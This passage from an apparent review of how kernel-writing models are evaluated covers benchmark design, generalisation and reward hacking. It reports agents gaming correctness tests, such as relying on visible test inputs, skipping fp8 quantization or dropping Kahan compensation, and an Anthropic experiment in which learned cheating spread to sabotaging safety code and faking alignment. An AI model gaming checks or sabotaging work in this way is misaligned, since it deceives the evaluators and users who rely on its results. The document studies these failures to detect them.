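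Zhang and colleagues also searched for shortcuts among the 453 kernels that still beat the reference. Two language models read the code and agreed on six suspicious kernels, and manual review confirmed that four of them used shortcuts. When the evaluators removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked for new kernels, none of these shortcuts remained exploitable. The count would not include shortcuts that only one of the language models noticed. Hiding the inputs is also an easy way to test a trained model. If the model has learned to rely on them, it should lose more of its score than its starting model does.

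Another approach is to measure something the reward ignores, such as peak memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised the program's peak memory use. The model saved memory on 82% of Level 1 tasks but only 36% of Level 3 tasks. If memory use rose along with speed over a training run, the model would be gaining speed partly by using more memory.

### New operators, sizes and hardware

A task removed from the training set can still closely match one that remains, because the same softmax can appear under different names, in different code and inside larger operations. Liu and colleagues excluded test cases from AMDKernelVault by source and task identifier but did not search the whole collection for functionally equivalent tasks, so they describe their results as specific to the benchmarks they used. Kevin's 80 new test tasks follow the same design as its training tasks, so they too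 test how well the model handles variations on familiar work.

A harder test would exclude a whole family of operations, such as every kind of running sum, from both the warm start and reinforcement learning. Success on those operations would show that the model can apply what it learned about memory and threads to a computation it was not trained on.

Running an old kernel at a new input size tests only that kernel, which may be legitimately specialized. To test the model, the evaluator should state the new size in the prompt and request a new kernel. Baronio and colleagues caution that their measured speedups hold only for KernelBench's sizes on their H200 GPUs. Liu and colleagues report that their trained model's common errors include indexing that works only at particular sizes.

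Their results on a second benchmark, ROCmBench, are more encouraging. It contains 31 Triton kernels for AMD GPUs. With three rounds of feedback, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 2 of them and the trained version solved 13. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11. The improvement over the starting model is large, but the lead over Claude is only two kernels, and Claude's correct kernels were faster on average (1.82 times the baseline speed, against 1.61 for the trained model's).

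Liu and colleagues also took HIP kernels optimized on AMD's MI325 GPUs and ran them on the older MI250. The ten fastest correct kernels had an average speedup of 1.68. Some of the optimization carried over, but it is hard to tell how much because there is no matching figure for the same kernels on the MI325. The average also leaves out kernels outside the top ten, including any that became slower than their baseline. Timing every kernel and its baseline on both GPUs would be more informative.

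Moving a finished kernel to another chip is different from asking a model to write for an unfamiliar one. AMDKernelVault's Triton experiments come closer to the second test. The model was trained on MI325X GPUs and evaluated on the newer MI355X, so its large gain on TritonBench-G seems to have carried over to different hardware. Triton makes this easier than HIP would, because its compiler adapts the low-level instructions to each chip. Correctness also depends less on the hardware than speed does.

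### Inside a serving framework

In practice, a kernel is part of a larger program, whose developers care about the program's answers and response time. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from changes that developers had already accepted into PyTorch or into vLLM and SGLang, two popular systems for serving language models. Thirteen tasks require a faster version of an existing Triton kernel, seven require a bug fix or new feature, and eleven require a new kernel.

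Each model worked through a simple coding agent that could search the project's files. The evaluators then inserted its kernel into the framework and applied three tests:

1. The project's unit tests check the kernel's output.
2. A benchmark checks that the language model running in the framework still answers as accurately as before.
3. A separate program sends requests to the framework and measures the time to the first token and the time per later token. Both speeds must be at least 98% of those with the human developers' kernel.

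The evaluators tested four general models on 31 tasks, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gives 155 attempts. The kernel passed all the unit tests in 43.2% of attempts, but only 18.7% of attempts succeeded overall. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, completed 8 of the 31 tasks. The average success rate was 31.4% for fixes and features, 23.1% for optimizations and 5.5% for new kernels.

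The gap between 43.2% and 18.7% shows how much an isolated test can miss. In one case, a generated kernel computed part of a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through a few of many small networks. The kernel split a sum among threads, so the order of addition changed from run to run, and it rounded the partial results differently from the original. It passed every unit test, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined when the framework called the kernel in dozens of layers and over thousands of generated tokens. No fixed tolerance for the kernel would have been right for every use, because the harm depends on how the rest of the model handles the errors.

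Only 47.7% of the kernels that passed the unit tests reportedly preserved accuracy, but this figure probably covers a small number of cases. In one category, three model configurations completed tasks even though none of their kernels passed the accuracy test, which makes sense only if some tasks had no accuracy test and could succeed without one. The evaluators also used RTX 3090 graphics cards, and the relative speed of two kernels could differ on the data-centre GPUs that usually run these frameworks.

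Timing whole responses makes several shortcuts useless. A program that hides its work on another stream, for example, still delays the response. But the method is insensitive to kernels that take up little of the total time. If a kernel accounts for a share f of the response time and a replacement runs s times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If f, the original kernel's share of total runtime, is 2%, a replacement that runs at half the speed lowers overall speed to 1/1.02, or 0.980, of the original and just passes the speed test. If f is 20%, the same replacement lowers it to 0.83 and fails. Evaluators therefore also need to time the kernel on its own.

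The errors also suggest where kernel training might help. Of the attempts that failed a unit test, 65% broke Triton's rules, often by calling functions that don't exist. In one, the model used `tl.min`, which finds the smallest value in an array, where it needed `tl.minimum`, which compares two values. A warm start on working Triton code should reduce such mistakes. In another 29%, the model misunderstood what the kernel had to do within the project. KernelBench-style training is less likely to fix this because its tasks have no surrounding project. Both are predictions, as Huang and colleagues did not test a model trained specifically on kernels.

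### New ability or more frequent success

A trained model may solve more tasks on the first attempt only because it more often writes kernels that the original model could already write occasionally. This is plausible because reinforcement learning starts from the model's own successes. To test it, the evaluator gives the original and trained models many attempts at each task and counts the tasks each model solves at least once.

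A trained model's advantage can shrink as both it and the starting model get more attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate of a single attempt at some task from 1% to 30%. With 128 independent attempts, the starting model has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, and the trained model is almost certain to. With 500, the starting model reaches 99%, and the advantage nearly disappears. Earlier research on mathematics problems, which Baronio and colleagues cite, found that starting models can even overtake trained ones when both get many attempts.

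Kevin's lead narrowed in relative terms but did not disappear. The table shows the share of 100 test tasks solved with different numbers of attempts. Each trajectory contains up to eight kernels, with feedback between them.

| Model | One trajectory, on average | Best of 16 trajectories | Best of 128 separate kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 11% | 56% | 54% |
| Single-turn training | 45% | 82% | 73% |
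| Kevin, multi-turn training | 46% | 82% | 76% |

Kevin succeeded about four times as often as its starting model with one trajectory, and solved about one and a half times as many tasks with sixteen. The results for separate kernels imply that Kevin solved at least 22 tasks on which the starting model failed 128 times in a row. This is fairly strong evidence that training changed the model in a way that matters in practice.

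Baronio and colleagues also plotted the speedup of the best kernel against the number of trajectories. The single-turn curve flattened towards the end, while Kevin's kept climbing. They suggest that single-turn training narrowed the range of solutions the model tries and that multi-turn training preserved it. The curves come from one training run of each kind and cover at most sixteen trajectories, so they cannot show what would happen with thousands of attempts.

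A model that fails a task in all 128 attempts may still be able to solve it, since its true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Sampling can never show that the rate is exactly zero, and a language model gives almost any program some tiny probability. A more useful test is therefore whether the starting model would succeed within a practical number of attempts.

AMDKernelVault's results by difficulty look more dramatic. They show a large improvement when each task gets few attempts, but leave open whether the untrained model could have solved the same tasks with more. On the 65 TritonBench-G tasks where reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 6 to 28, the untrained Qwen3-8B had solved none. But each task received only three rounds of attempts, or at most 195 kernels in total. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with an average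 success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if the tasks were equally hard, 100 attempts at each would solve more than three quarters of them.

The warm start further complicates the question because it showed the model kernels written by larger models, which could have introduced techniques that Qwen3-8B would almost never have found on its own. Reinforcement learning may then have made those techniques more reliable. Separating the two effects would require many samples from the model before the warm start, after it, and after reinforcement learning.

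Liu and colleagues report results for up to five independent samples on ROCmBench, but only for finished models. Their model rose from 27.1% with one sample to 41.9% with five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 17.4% to 35.5%, so the gap shrank from 9.7 to 6.5 percentage points. They don't report results for the untrained Qwen3-8B, which would be the relevant comparison.

The correctness test also needs to be more reliable when a model gets many attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong kernel that passes the test, 128 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one. An untrained model could then seem to catch up with the trained one because the test accepted wrong kernels. Before concluding that the untrained model has caught up, the evaluator should apply the strictest available checks to the first few successes on each task.

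Training would be valuable even if it only made existing successes more frequent, because anyone who needs a kernel spends compute on every failed attempt and has to find the successful one. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about new operators. A model that has only become more reliable should improve little on tasks where its starting model almost never succeeds.

### KernelBench-Hard and the cause of a shortcut

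Evaluations of general coding agents often reveal the same shortcuts that appear in kernel training. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) gives agents hard kernel problems on a recent NVIDIA workstation GPU. The original version has seven problems, including a matrix multiplication in the 8-bit format fp8 and a step like those that serving systems use to generate text. A kernel that passes a correctness test is scored by the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth it achieves, so a slow PyTorch reference cannot inflate the score.

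Arledge documents two problems where agents can skip part of the work under this scoring. In the fp8 multiplication, some agents convert the numbers to bf16 and reach 80–90% of the peak without doing the fp8 quantization. A language model judge catches only some of these cases. The second problem is a softmax with Kahan compensation, which tracks the rounding error in a sum and corrects for it. Agents that leave out the correction still pass because the test inputs are not extreme enough to reveal the difference, and their kernels run about twice as fast.

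Agents also write genuine kernels on these benchmarks. A newer description of the project, Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, covers six such problems on three types of GPU and a separate track for megakernels, which perform a series of operations in a single launch. Claude Fable 5 wrote the first megakernel that Arledge accepted as genuine, and it ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference. Arledge publishes a full transcript of every run and audits it for shortcuts before listing the result, and several impressive results have failed the audit.

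None of this shows why an agent takes a shortcut. An agent may leave out Kahan compensation because most of the public code it learned from does, because earlier coding tasks rewarded it for passing tests by any means, because the prompt emphasized speed, or because it judged the compensation unnecessary for the given inputs. The kernel would look the same in all four cases. A library call is even harder to interpret, since a good programmer would often use one unless the instructions forbade it.

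To trace a shortcut to kernel rewards, researchers need to test the model on the same prompts before and after training with those rewards. It is better still to compare two training runs that differ only in the reward, as DR. KERNEL did with and without a check for kernel launches. A benchmark of released models provides neither comparison, so it can't show that the reward caused a shortcut.

### Whether shortcuts spread to other behavior

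A model that learns to exploit a kernel test might also exploit other tests, or behave badly where there is no test. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with a success code. They provided this information through additional training documents or the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable.

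As the model learned to cheat, other bad behavior also increased, although the training did not reward that behavior directly. When researchers asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. It also cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the problems remained when it worked as an agent.

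When the training prompt presented exploiting the environment as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misaligned behavior fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the misbehavior spread because the model treated the shortcut as a violation, not only because of the code it learned to write.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 80 exploitable environments, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion. But neither experiment studied kernel training alone. Both used environments chosen for being exploitable, and in the first experiment the researchers also taught the model the tricks beforehand. A kernel project usually produces both honest successes and shortcuts. Some projects forbid shortcuts that others allow, such as leaving a convolution to PyTorch, so these shortcuts may teach the model little about breaking rules.

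A kernel project could test for this spread directly by training two models from the same starting point on the same tasks, one with a weak oracle and the other with a strict one. Both models and the starting model would then attempt ordinary programming tasks with exploitable tests, as well as agent tasks unrelated to kernels. If only the model trained with the weak oracle cheated more than the starting model, the shortcuts would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would more likely be something else in the training, or shortcuts that the strict oracle also missed. None of the kernel projects discussed here reports such a comparison.
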